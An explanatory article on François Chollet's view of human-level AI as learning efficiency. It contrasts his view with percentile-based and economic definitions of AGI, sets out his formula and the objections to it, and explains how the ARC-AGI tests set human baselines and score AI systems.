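# François Chollet's definition of human-level AI as learning efficiency

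## Performance rank and learning efficiency as meanings of human-level AI

Human-level AI means artificial intelligence that matches people in general mental ability. Many researchers use the phrase as a near-synonym for artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a term that dates from 1997. Neither phrase has an agreed definition, partly because "human" could mean almost anyone. A machine might match the average adult, the median worker who has trained for a job, or the best expert alive. These are very different levels on the same scale, because each is judged by ranking the machine's results among people's results.

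François Chollet, an AI researcher who worked at Google when he published his theory in 2019, instead measures how efficiently a system learns tasks that neither it nor its makers prepared for. He also created the ARC-AGI tests, a series of puzzles and games that put the idea into practice.

Suppose two systems learn an unfamiliar card game, and both end up better than 90 percent of the adults who play it. One needed five games to reach that level, and the other needed five million. They have the same performance percentile, which is the share of a chosen group of people whom a system outperforms at a task, but their learning efficiency, as Chollet measures it, may be very different.

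### Ranking machines against people

The clearest percentile scheme comes from Google DeepMind. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) grade a system on performance, which is how well it does a task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard.

| Level | Performance required | Example at a narrow task |
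|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | Calculator software |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | The grammar checker Grammarly |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | The game-playing programs Deep Blue and AlphaGo |
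| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

From Level 2 up, systems are compared with adults who already have the skill. A system that writes English is compared only with people who are literate and fluent in English. The 50th percentile is therefore a higher standard than it sounds, because the median chess player is much better at chess than the median adult. A "Competent AGI" must meet that standard on most cognitive tasks, and in September 2023 Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT and its rivals one level lower, at "Emerging". Both card-game systems would be at Level 3 for their one game, and the thresholds don't depend on how much either one practiced.

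The scheme does take learning into account. Morris and colleagues include the ability to learn new skills among the tasks a general system must handle, and they cite Chollet for this ability. They call it "essential to generality" because nobody can tune a system in advance for every use. This brings them a good deal closer to Chollet than the percentiles alone suggest. A tester could give both card-game systems a second unfamiliar game, allow ten rounds of practice, and rank the results against people who had the same ten rounds. The system that needed five million games of practice for the first game would probably do badly.

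The two positions still differ in how much weight they give to learning. *Levels of AGI* lists learning as one of many requirements and leaves open whether a system must meet any particular one to reach a given level. The paper also does not supply a benchmark, a shared set of test tasks with a fixed scoring method. It therefore does not settle how much a failure to learn would lower the rating of a system that excels at everything else.

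A later framework from the same company makes learning more visible. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and learning. They also change the comparison group to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. A system gets a separate percentile for each faculty. The resulting profile would show if a system was above the median person in nine faculties but far below in learning, which a single average would hide. However, good tests of learning hardly exist yet. Google's announcement of the framework, *Measuring progress toward AGI*, lists learning among the five abilities with the largest gap in available tests.

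Burnell and colleagues also complain that no earlier benchmark, including Chollet's, covers the full breadth of human cognition. That accurately describes ARC-AGI, which deliberately leaves out language and acquired knowledge.

### The well-educated adult and the paid worker

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI by performance without using percentiles. An AI has to equal or surpass "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human cognitive abilities that psychologists developed from a century of mental-test results. The list has ten parts, each worth 10 percent of a total score, and 100 percent counts as AGI. By the paper's scoring, OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) reached 27 percent and GPT-5 (2025) reached 57 percent.

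The adult in this definition is rather exceptional. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a full score means mastery of everything they test, which is more than a college degree certifies, and presumably few graduates would reach it.

Two of the ten parts come close to Chollet's concerns. One is on-the-spot reasoning, the ability to solve new problems without relying on learned habits, and Hendrycks and colleagues place the ARC-AGI puzzles there. The other is long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information, on which both GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero. Together they make up a fifth of the total, so a system could score 80 percent with no capacity for either. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90 percent overall and zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the score for each part alongside the total.

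Economic definitions judge AI by the work it can do rather than by a battery of mental tests. The best known is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues approve of this definition because it provides a usable measure and does not depend on how a system works internally. But they object that some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear price. They also note that a system has to be in use before it earns anything, so a legal or social barrier could keep a capable machine from counting as AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone brings in billions without being intelligent.

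Versions of the economic test vary widely in what they require. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, when an AI might start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang answered that AGI in this sense had already arrived, then added that the company would not have to stay that valuable. Fortune (2026), which reported the exchange, noted that few AI researchers accept this definition. It is narrower than most, since building one successful company might not require the full range of human abilities.

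An employer who wanted a card player would have no reason to care which of the two systems did the job. The five million practice games might make one of them more expensive, but the added expense would not count as a shortfall in intelligence.

### Matching how people learn

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop and which runs the ARC-AGI tests, has a definition in which the practice games do count. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the third version of the tests, counts a system as AGI if it can learn "any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". This definition sets both a range of tasks, which is as wide as human ability, and a rate of learning.

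Suppose people typically need about five games to get good at the card game. The five-game system then meets the standard for this one skill, and the five-million-game system misses it by a factor of a million, however well it now plays. Learning in five games is less impressive if the system could already play a nearly identical game, and Chollet's formal definition accounts for this.

Learning efficiency is harder to measure in modern AI systems because they can improve at two different stages. Pretraining is the first long phase of building a model, when developers adjust it to fit an enormous body of data. Test-time reasoning is the computation a finished model uses to work through a particular problem. Five million practice games would normally be part of training, while five games could fit into a single session with a finished model. Chollet cares most about what happens in the session,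 when the task is new and the developers can no longer help.

Chollet applied this standard to his own test, ARC, on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024, when he was asked whether a score of 80 percent by a large language model would put such models on track to AGI. He doubted that a model would reach that score within a year. He also said that one would have to look at how the model got the score, because training on "millions or billions of puzzles" similar to the test would still be memorization.

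### What Chollet rejects

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) criticizes AI researchers for measuring progress by pitting machines against people at particular tasks, above all board games and video games. Chollet objects to treating skill alone as a measure of intelligence, since developers can produce skill by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data. He accepts skill as a measure of success when the task itself is the goal, as when someone only wants a program that plays chess well.

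Chollet traces the disagreement to two founders of the field. Marvin Minsky defined AI in 1968 as the science of making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. On this view, performing the right tasks is enough. The other view, which Chollet takes from a paraphrase of John McCarthy, is that AI is about machines handling tasks they have never seen and that nobody prepared them for. Chollet's definition follows this second view. He later compared skill to driving on an existing road network and intelligence to building roads to places nobody has reached, according to The Decoder.

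Chollet and his foundation, ARC Prize, distinguish intelligence from the ability to do economically valuable work. *ARC-AGI Series*, the foundation's overview of its tests, accepts that automating most such work is a useful goal but calls it "an incorrect measure of intelligence". In a 2025 talk, according to a summary published by getAbstract, Chollet contrasted machines that automate valuable tasks with machines that tackle problems without prior preparation.

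Chollet's 2019 paper came out four years before *Levels of AGI*, and he does not seem to have discussed percentile schemes by name since, so the contrast has to be inferred from his argument. A percentile measures skill by comparing a system's results with people's results, and it leaves out the knowledge and practice behind them. But *Levels of AGI* also requires learning, so his argument applies more strongly to its thresholds than to its scheme as a whole.

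### How deep the difference goes

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, also divide definitions of AGI into those based on what a system can already do and those based on what it can learn to do. They prefer the second kind, partly because speed of adaptation to a new task is a single measurable quantity, whereas a definition based on existing abilities requires an ever-growing set of benchmarks. Still, they reject Chollet's version. They argue that people are good at the narrow set of things that evolution made important to them, so a standard based on people should not be called "general". Chollet himself concedes that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. The objection applies more to the name AGI than to the measurement, since one can compare a machine's learning with a person's without believing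 that people can learn everything.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, describes the DeepMind levels, the well-educated-adult score and Chollet's efficiency as three separate quantities rather than three estimates of the same thing. That seems right, but his remark that Chollet rejects performance altogether as the unit of measurement seems too strong. Learning efficiency is the rate at which a system gains skill, so a tester has to measure how well two systems play a card game before asking how many games each needed to reach that level.

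Aguilera Briones also points out that a phrase like "better than the average human" depends on an unstated choice of people, tasks and conditions. Chollet's definition has the same problem, since "as efficiently as a human can" could refer to a quick learner or a slow one. The ARC Prize Foundation has had to set a human baseline by testing members of the public and, in ARC-AGI-3, using the median player among those who finished each level.

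The choice of definition made a visible difference in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Huang announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observed that neither man had named a definition or a test. The ARC Prize Foundation had both, and Astra had just beaten the foundation's human baseline for learning unfamiliar games in few moves. But the foundation declined to call the model AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its definition covers any skill a human can acquire, and the games are far simpler than the real world because their rules and goals are fixed.

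## Why Chollet says skill does not show intelligence, and what he measures instead

Chollet objects to skill as a measure of intelligence because developers can produce it with built-in knowledge, as IBM's engineers did with Deep Blue, or with unlimited training data. Neither necessarily makes the machine better at learning other things.

Chollet illustrates the use of data with a lookup table that stores a huge number of game situations, each with a good move. In a new situation, the program finds the closest stored one and plays its move. With enough entries, he says, this program could master any video game for which developers can generate unlimited data. Adding entries would not make it better at an unfamiliar game, because they don't improve its method.

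Chollet's real example was OpenAI Five, a program that played the team video game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people well below champion level found reliable ways to beat it within days. It also played only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. Chollet thought the deep learning models of 2019 were all conceptually similar to the lookup table, though he accepted that later ones might generalize better. The foundation's 2026 paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, says newer reasoning models have some ability to adapt to new tasks.

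Skill is good evidence of intelligence in a person. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it using a general ability that would have worked on many other subjects. The inference fails for a machine that became skilled in some other way. In 1973 the AI pioneer Allen Newell expected chess to require planning, reasoning and several kinds of learning. Humans do use these to play chess, but Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 without most of them, and researchers learned little about human thought from its victory. Chollet attributes the intelligence in a chess program to its programmers.

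If skill alone doesn't show which of two systems is more intelligent, a tester has to compare what each needed to become skilled. When both start with similar knowledge and learn a task that is new to them, the more intelligent one reaches a given level of skill with less practice.

### When the test covers many tasks

This argument is easiest to accept for a single game. Percentile schemes such as DeepMind's cover most cognitive tasks, and a lookup table for all of those would be hard to build. Chollet objects to broad tests because developers know the tasks in advance. They can train a system on each one or build in the relevant knowledge, so adding tasks only measures more skills.

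Psychologists avoid this problem by assuming that people haven't seen the questions on an intelligence test, but the assumption doesn't hold for machines. In the 1960s a researcher named Evans wrote a program that solved geometric analogy questions from such tests. In Chollet's view, Evans had worked out how to solve the questions, and the program only recorded his method.

Chollet therefore wants to test what he calls developer-aware generalization, the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developers have met before. Machine learning researchers usually consider only whether the situations are new to the system. An image classifier that labels new photographs of cats and dogs generalizes in the usual sense but not in Chollet's, because its developers knew it would have to label cats and dogs.

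The reply works well against a fixed, published list of tasks. It is much weaker if testers choose the tasks after the developers have finished the system, which a percentile scheme allows. Even when developers know the tasks, breadth is probably some evidence of intelligence, since adding skills one at a time takes more resources with every task on the list.

### The formula

Chollet states his definition in terms of algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in something by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A solution to a task is itself a program, so its length can serve as a unit. If a system's starting knowledge would let someone write the solution with half as much new code, that knowledge accounts for half the solution. The intelligence of a system is then

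$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T \cdot \theta_T \sum_{C} P_C \cdot \frac{GD}{P + E} \right]$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $T$, scope | A task, and the range of tasks over which the tester measures intelligence |
| $\omega_T$ | The value the tester places on solving that task |
| $\theta_T$ | The level of skill that counts as solving it |
| $C$ | A curriculum, meaning one possible course of practice and feedback that brings the system to the required skill |
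| $P_C$ | The probability that the system goes through that curriculum |
| $GD$ | Generalization difficulty, or how far the final task goes beyond what training reveals |
| $P$ | Priors, the share of the solution that the system's starting state already accounts for |
| $E$ | Experience, the relevant new information the system receives while learning, measured against the length of the solution |

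The sum includes only successful curricula, so a system that learns the task half the time scores lower than one that always learns it.

Generalization difficulty ($GD$) measures how much of a task's full solution is missing from the shortest rule that fits the training data. Chollet gives an example with two labeled points on a line: the point at −0.75 is "false" and the point at 0.15 is "true". The shortest rule that fits both is "true if above zero", but it fails on a third point, −0.1, which is also "true". A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets the third point right, because it keeps information that the shortest rule discards.

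Chollet's wording contradicts his formula here. In words, he defines $GD$ as the share of the solution that the shortest training-time program explains. His formula is

$$GD = \frac{H(\text{solution} \mid \text{training-time program, starting system})}{H(\text{solution})}$$

where $H$ is the length of the shortest program, given whatever stands after the bar. This is the share left unexplained. The formula must be what he means, because he adds that a task has zero difficulty when the training-time program already solves it.

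Experience, $E$, measures the useful information in practice that a learner has not yet absorbed, rather than the number of practice rounds. If a fast learner absorbs everything useful in the first 10 rounds of a 100-round course, the other 90 add nothing to its $E$. For a slow learner that needs all 100, every round counts, because information it failed to absorb counts again when it reappears. The card player that needed five million games could therefore have a very large $E$ even though the game's rules are simple.

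Suppose two systems reach the same skill at one task. If $\omega$ and $\theta$ both equal 1 and each system has only one possible curriculum, with probability 1, the formula reduces to the fraction.

| | Priors | Experience | Generalization difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.33 |
| System B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 / 0.7 = 0.43 |

The two systems have equal skill and experience, but A scores more than five times as high. B's starting knowledge makes the denominator larger. It also makes the numerator smaller, because a system doesn't have to work out what it already knows. Apart from small constants, $GD$ cannot exceed $1 - P$. In this case, each effect alone would lower the score by a factor of 2.33.

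### The typical person and the expert

Chollet says a machine can be fairly compared with people only if it can learn the same range of tasks as a typical human. The tester then compares how efficiently each side reaches a fixed level of skill, which Chollet sets at that of a human expert. He does not count comparing the highest skill each can reach as a comparison of intelligence.

To define "human-level," Chollet uses the typical person to decide which tasks belong in the test and the expert to set how well the learner must eventually do them. A machine that became far better than any expert would still fail if it needed vastly more practice than people do.

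The definition still doesn't specify whose learning speed is the standard. Most people who take up chess never become experts, and those who do may well learn faster than average, so a machine that only matched the experts' learning speed could already learn faster than the typical learner.

The formula puts priors and experience on a single scale, so in principle a tester could compare systems that start with very different knowledge. Chollet considers this impractical and recommends comparing only systems with similar priors. For the human side he relies on Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology about the basic notions people are born with. It has four parts:

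- objects, which hold together, persist and affect each other by contact
- agents, which pursue goals
- small numbers and simple arithmetic
- elementary geometry, such as distance and the difference between inside and outside

A fair test should need nothing else. That rules out language, learned symbols such as arrows, and games like chess that some people have practiced. The ARC puzzles follow this rule as closely as Chollet could manage, but he admits that psychologists haven't settled the list. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, a dialogue about Chollet's paper, cites research suggesting that there may be a fifth part, for social partners.

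### Nobody can calculate the score

No general procedure can compute the length of the shortest program for a given output. Gurevich points out that no computable function can even approximate it to within a fixed margin of error.

He also shows that $GD$ can depend heavily on the choice of programming language. Suppose the unexplained part of a solution has length 1 and the whole solution has length 100, so $GD$ is 0.01. In a language that makes both a million units longer, $GD$ becomes 1,000,001 / 1,000,100, which is almost 1. The same task is now rated nearly the hardest possible instead of nearly the easiest. Testers could agree on one plain language, as Gurevich grants, but they still couldn't compute the lengths.

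In *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence*, Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues (2021) developed a computable substitute for Chollet's measure. They had AI systems write programs in one simplified language and scored each program by its resemblance to a reference solution. They estimated generalization difficulty from how much a task differed from the nearest ones in training. Their method only works for tasks that can be expressed in that language.

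Gurevich regards the formula as motivation and doesn't think Chollet's approach depends on it. He seems right, because if two learners start with similar knowledge, a tester can count how much practice each one needs without knowing the length of any program. *ARC-AGI-3* does something like this by counting moves in an unfamiliar game, and it treats the count as a stand-in for data, time, computing power and risk. But comparing these counts is fair only to the extent that the players started with similar knowledge.

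### The choice of tasks

The score also depends on which tasks the tester includes and how much weight each one gets, and Chollet says openly that these choices are subjective. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to avoid them. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they include every environment that a computer can describe, provided the total reward on offer is limited:

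$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ is an environment, and $V$ is the total reward the agent can expect there. $K$ is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count the most. Legg and Hutter call the measure "in no way anthropocentric".

Chollet thinks a universal scale of intelligence is the wrong goal, because human intelligence is itself specialized. People are good at finding a short route through a small set of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. People might therefore rank rather low on a universal scale, and Legg and Hutter themselves suspect that some learning algorithms could compete with humans on it. Human tasks seem the obvious choice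 for deciding whether a machine is human-level.

The universal measure also involves arbitrary choices. $K$ depends on a reference computer, and Legg and Hutter concede that changing the computer can change which of two agents scores higher. Like Chollet's formula, the measure is uncomputable. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes a practical test hard to build.

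Legg and Hutter's measure and Chollet's both reward fast learning from data, and neither counts computing power. Legg and Hutter argue that a rat with human learning ability wouldn't be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. Chollet suggests that others might add computing power to his formula. Unlike Chollet's, Legg and Hutter's measure has no term for priors, so built-in knowledge can only help an agent's score.

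Pfister and Jud (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, take a position between these two. They accept Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence and also give credit for needing less knowledge. But they rate an agent more highly if it can achieve more diverse goals in more diverse worlds, and neither the goals nor the worlds have to relate to human life.

### Knowledge, age and learning curves

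Chollet's definition can count a system as less intelligent because it knows more, which may seem odd. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) describes a language model that reliably solves problems of a certain kind but can no longer learn, because its developers have frozen it. Under that paper's definition, the model is intelligent within its domain, and learning efficiency, which Chollet measures, is a separate dimension of intelligence. Chollet would call the frozen model a "skill program", his term for what an intelligent system produces when it learns.

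Much of this dispute is about the word "intelligence", since both sides can agree on what the frozen model can and cannot do. When Gurevich asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant about Chollet's definition, Valiant wanted to know what real-world phenomenon it corresponds to. Chollet wanted a definition that would give researchers a goal, and he doesn't claim in his paper that his is the only true one.

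Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, objects that children learn better than adults, so Chollet's definition would imply that people become less intelligent as they grow up. Faster learning in some areas wouldn't establish this, because Chollet's formula averages over the whole range of tasks and accounts for what the adult already knows. If children did score higher on that average, the definition would conflict with ordinary usage. Legg and Hutter attribute the disagreement about children to time scale, since an adult can do more immediately but a child may adapt faster.

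Chen also imagines two students whose learning curves cross. One learns quickly up to 90 percent and then slows down, while the other starts slowly but is faster after that point. Chollet compares learners at a fixed skill threshold, so which student scores higher may depend on the threshold, and a result means little unless the threshold is stated. Chen is wrong, however, to say that Chollet assumes unlimited data, since Chollet's formula gives a lower score to a system that needs more data.

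Priors are hard to separate from intelligence because some knowledge is about how to learn. Chollet wants to count knowledge about the world as priors but leave out learning strategies, because those are the intelligence he is trying to measure. He admits that the boundary is blurry, and his formula doesn't separate the two, since $P$ covers the entire starting system, including its learning procedure.

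### Evolution and childhood

People bring the results of evolution and childhood to any test, and language models bring their pretraining. Chollet argues that evolution passes on very little information, because natural selection can only preserve knowledge that affected survival and stayed true for a very long time. He concludes that innate human knowledge is limited and that other primates share much of it.

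Experience since childhood is harder to account for, because adults have spent decades handling objects and finding their way around rooms, which is practice with the notions that Core Knowledge covers. In Chollet's simplified setup, every system starts each task with only its built-in priors. He says the setup could be extended to lifelong learning, and a comparison with real adults seems to need that extension. In practice, he chooses tasks for which schooling and culture give little help.

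Pretraining lowers a model's intelligence score very little if the knowledge gained is irrelevant to the task, because such knowledge adds almost nothing to $P$, the prior knowledge term. A model that has read an encyclopedia should score only slightly lower on a spatial puzzle for having read it. The score would fall much further if the training had included many puzzles of the same kind. Outsiders often can't check whether it did. Nobody has a way to measure an adult's upbringing and a model's training on the same scale. A tester can therefore show that people need less practice than a model on a new task, but it is much less certain that they need less information in total.

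### Jobs and risks

A program that does an accountant's work affects accountants whether it learned from ten examples or ten billion, and the same goes for a program that can break into computers. Chen also worries that Chollet's definition could slow work on the accurate models that people want now.

Chollet concedes that performance is the right measure when the task itself is the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* adds that AI agents will transform software engineering and eventually most of the economy.

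The concession applies only when the task stays as originally specified, and many jobs change. Chollet's examples are self-driving cars, household robots and personal assistants, all of which face situations their designers didn't plan for. A buyer who tests such a system on past situations still won't know how well it will handle new ones. Regulators have a similar problem, because a performance test can show whether a system has a known dangerous skill but not how quickly it could learn a new one.

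## How the ARC-AGI tests use ordinary people to set the human level

Comparing a machine's learning with a person's requires tasks that are new to both and results from people who tried them. The first two versions of ARC-AGI use puzzles made of colored grids, and the third uses small video games. Between 2019 and 2026, the human comparison group grew from three people with high IQs to hundreds of paid members of the public.

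### A grid puzzle

Each puzzle starts with a few examples, usually two to five. Each example is a pair of grids, and the same unstated rule turns every input grid into its output grid. The solver then gets a new input grid and has to draw its output. The grids have at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colors.

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC-AGI-2*, give an example in which the inputs contain colored rectangles with holes in them, along with other shapes that also have holes. A person might solve it like this:

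1. Compare each input with its output, and notice that the shapes have changed color.
2. Look for something that predicts the new color. Size and position are natural guesses, but the number of holes is what works.
3. Work out that the rectangles are a key. A shape with two holes takes the color of the rectangle with two holes.
4. Count the holes in the new grid, look up each color, and draw the whole output, including its height and width.

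The solver gets two attempts (three under the original rules), and one wrong cell makes an answer wrong. The puzzle requires some counting and a sense of what an object is, both part of Core Knowledge, but the solver doesn't need to have already seen this color code.

### From five solvers to 1,729

When Chollet released the first puzzles in 2019, his evidence that people could solve them came from three people with high IQs. Working separately, at least one of them solved each task. Two people later tried the private tasks, which competition organizers keep hidden. They scored 97 and 98 percent and together solved every task, as Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025*. These results were good evidence that people could solve the puzzles, but poor evidence of how ordinary people would do. Chollet and his co-authors later listed the lack of reliable human data among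 the faults of ARC-AGI-1.

LeGris, Vong and colleagues at New York University (2024), in *H-ARC*, gave the 800 public tasks to 1,729 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Most workers got five random tasks, with three attempts at each, and ten to twelve people tried a typical task. On average, they solved 76.2 percent of the training tasks and 64.2 percent of the harder evaluation tasks. About a quarter of the workers on the evaluation tasks quit early, so the evaluation average could be from 55.9 to 68.9 percent, depending on how those workers would have done on their remaining tasks.

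A third of the workers solved every evaluation task they tried, and a sixth solved none. But for 790 of the 800 tasks, or 98.8 percent, at least one worker found the solution.

LeGris and colleagues treat the average score as a measure of performance, meaning how well a typical online worker does for a given payment. Better pay or a different mix of people could change it. They treat the 98.8 percent figure as a measure of competence, meaning whether people can solve the tasks at all. That figure depends on the size of the panel, since giving each task to more people can raise it but not lower it.

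### The ARC-AGI-2 study

The foundation ran its own study for ARC-AGI-2. In three rounds between November 2024 and May 2025, 407 people worked alone at computers in conference rooms, mostly in San Diego. Each session lasted 90 minutes, and some people came more than once, for a total of 515 sessions. The foundation paid them $115 to $150 per session, plus $5 for every task they solved.

The participants made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 different test grids, and 8,277 of them (62 percent) succeeded. Chollet and colleagues count any look at a puzzle that lasted more than five seconds as an attempt, so the failures include attempts by people who glanced at a puzzle and moved on. The median attempt took 2.3 minutes.

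Participants also reported their occupation, industry, and experience with technology, programming, mathematics and puzzles. None of these had a clear, statistically significant relationship with their results. Chollet and colleagues conclude that the tasks test general problem solving rather than specialist knowledge, which seems reasonable. But the participants differed widely in speed and accuracy, and a person's job is a poor measure of ability, so another panel might have scored quite differently.

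The foundation left many candidate tasks out of the test, keeping a task only if at least two people solved it within two attempts. For a task with several test grids, solving one of them was enough at this stage. In the final set, between 2 and 10 people tried each task, and at least two solved it. The success rate was 75 percent when attempts were grouped by task and 66 percent when every attempted test grid counted equally.

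### What "humans solve 100 percent" means

The claim that humans can solve 100 percent of ARC-AGI-2 refers to the panel's combined results. Suppose ten people each try the same ten tasks, and exactly two people solve each task. The panel has solved 100 percent of the tasks, but the average person has solved 20 percent.

The real average is much higher than 20 percent, but there is no firm figure for the most important tasks. The foundation keeps these 120 tasks, called the semi-private set, unpublished and uses them to score commercial models through their online interfaces. A forum post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, estimates that people averaged 53 percent or lower on them. It divides the number of solvers per task, about 4.8 according to a chart in *ARC-AGI-2*, by the 9 or 10 people who the foundation says tried each task on average. If fewer people tried the semi-private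 tasks, the true figure would be higher. The post suggests that the 75 percent figure may be so much higher because it includes the easier training tasks. The foundation's website has also given an average of 60 percent without making clear which tasks it covers.

According to the same post, the human scores on the foundation's leaderboard can be confusing because they were measured differently. The 98 percent for ARC-AGI-1 is one person's result on 100 tasks, while the 100 percent for ARC-AGI-2 comes from the two-solver rule. A reader who compares them might think the second test is slightly easier for people, although its designers deliberately made it harder.

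Because the foundation kept only tasks that at least two panel members solved, the human score of 100 percent was certain before any AI took the test. Very hard puzzles can also pass this rule by luck. If only one person in ten can solve a puzzle, there is about a 26 percent chance that at least two people in a group of ten will solve it. Its recorded success rate would then be at least 20 percent, or at least double the true rate. By the forum author's count, more than 300 candidate tasks had fewer than two solvers, so very hard or ambiguous puzzles were fairly common, and some probably passed.

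The pay may have lowered the average scores. Participants had a fixed 90 minutes and earned $5 for each task they solved, so they could earn the most by skipping hard tasks. Some who failed a task might have solved it if they had kept going.

Choosing tasks this way makes sense if the goal is to find things that people can do and machines can't. An AI that fails nearly all of these puzzles clearly lacks something that ordinary people have, but a score of 60 percent is harder to interpret because it may already match the average tester's.

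### Learning a game from nothing

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games, 25 of them public. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colors. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. There are no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. The first level is easy, and later levels combine the rules from earlier ones.

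In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) asked people to think aloud while they played the public games, and collected 144 successful runs from 64 participants. In a maze game called TU93, one player guessed that a green spot was the goal and headed for it before confirming the guess. A player of the same game decided that an enemy was following the player's path and planned to lead it on a detour, without working out how long the enemy took to react. In BP35, a player thought an object was a teleport pipe like those in Mario games, then dropped the idea after trying it.

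In 37 of the 144 runs, players compared the games with things they knew from elsewhere. ARC Prize designs the games to require only Core Knowledge, but people evidently bring more than that to them, and the human results come from adults who have played other games.

For the official human baseline, ARC Prize tested 486 people at a center in San Francisco, with ten people assigned to each game. (ARC Prize's results announcement, *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, gives the number as 458.) Participants got $115 to $140 for 90 minutes, plus $5 for each game they finished. They could try each game only once, for at most 30 minutes. A game qualified only if at least two people completed every level.

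In the data that ARC Prize released on the public games, 145 of 342 plays, or 42 percent, reached the end of the game. The private games are harder. All ten players finished the public game r11l, but only 2 of 14 finished BP35, though at least eight of the other twelve completed six or more of its nine levels.

### The baseline and the scoring rule

ARC-AGI-3 measures action efficiency, or how few moves a player needs compared with the human baseline. To set the baseline for each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it from fewest moves to most and uses the middle person's move count. When an even number of people finish, it uses the higher of the two middle counts, which it calls the upper median.

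ARC Prize used to set the human baseline at the second-best player's number of moves. It switched to the median in 2026 after finding a level where an early choice, made before players could know which option was better, could prevent them from finishing in the fewest moves. Using one of the fastest players as the baseline made the comparison depend too much on luck.

An AI's score for a level is

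$$\left(\frac{\text{moves in the human baseline}}{\text{moves the AI took}}\right)^2$$

| Moves compared with the baseline | Score for the level |
|---|---|
| The same number | 100% |
| 1.5 times as many | 44% |
| Twice as many | 25% |
| Five times as many | 4% |
| Ten times as many | 1% |

Without the squaring, an AI that took twice the baseline number of moves would score 50 percent, which ARC Prize considered too generous. Only moves that affect the game count, so thinking does not lower the score. The last row of the table is mostly theoretical, because the rules in *ARC-AGI-3* end an official run once the AI has made five times the baseline number of moves on a level.

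An AI that beats the baseline can score more than 100 percent on a level. The text of *ARC-AGI-3* caps the score at 115 percent, but the paper's formula limits the ratio of moves to 1.15 and then squares it, which would allow 132 percent. ARC Prize's current rules, in *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, also set the maximum at 115 percent. An AI reaches it by using about 7 percent fewer moves than the baseline.

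Later levels count for more. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 has a weight of 2, and so on. An AI that matches the baseline on the first four levels of a five-level game and fails the last one scores

$$\frac{1+2+3+4}{1+2+3+4+5} = \frac{10}{15} = 66.7\%$$

Faster play on those four levels can't raise this score, because ARC Prize also caps each game's score at the weighted share of levels completed. The final score is the average across all games.

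Fast play on some levels can make up for a slow one if the AI finishes the game. An AI that scores 115 percent on each of the first four levels needs only 70 percent on the fifth to score 100 percent overall, and it can score 70 percent while using almost 20 percent more moves than the baseline. Under the current cap, an AI can therefore total 100 percent while falling short of the median on one level, although ARC Prize describes that total as matching or beating the median on every level.

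momom2, a forum commenter, objects that people score 100 percent by definition, since the baseline comes from those who succeeded. This is right about the typical tester, who would score well below 100 percent. Many testers never reach the last levels, which carry the most weight, and some of those who do are slower than the median. The group behind the baseline can also become very small. In the public game sp80, only 2 of 12 players finished the last level, so under the upper-median rule the slower of those two sets the standard.

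The human level can be set in other ways. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on a system for playing such games, also reports results on AI GameStore, a separate collection where the human reference is the median score of everyone who played each game.

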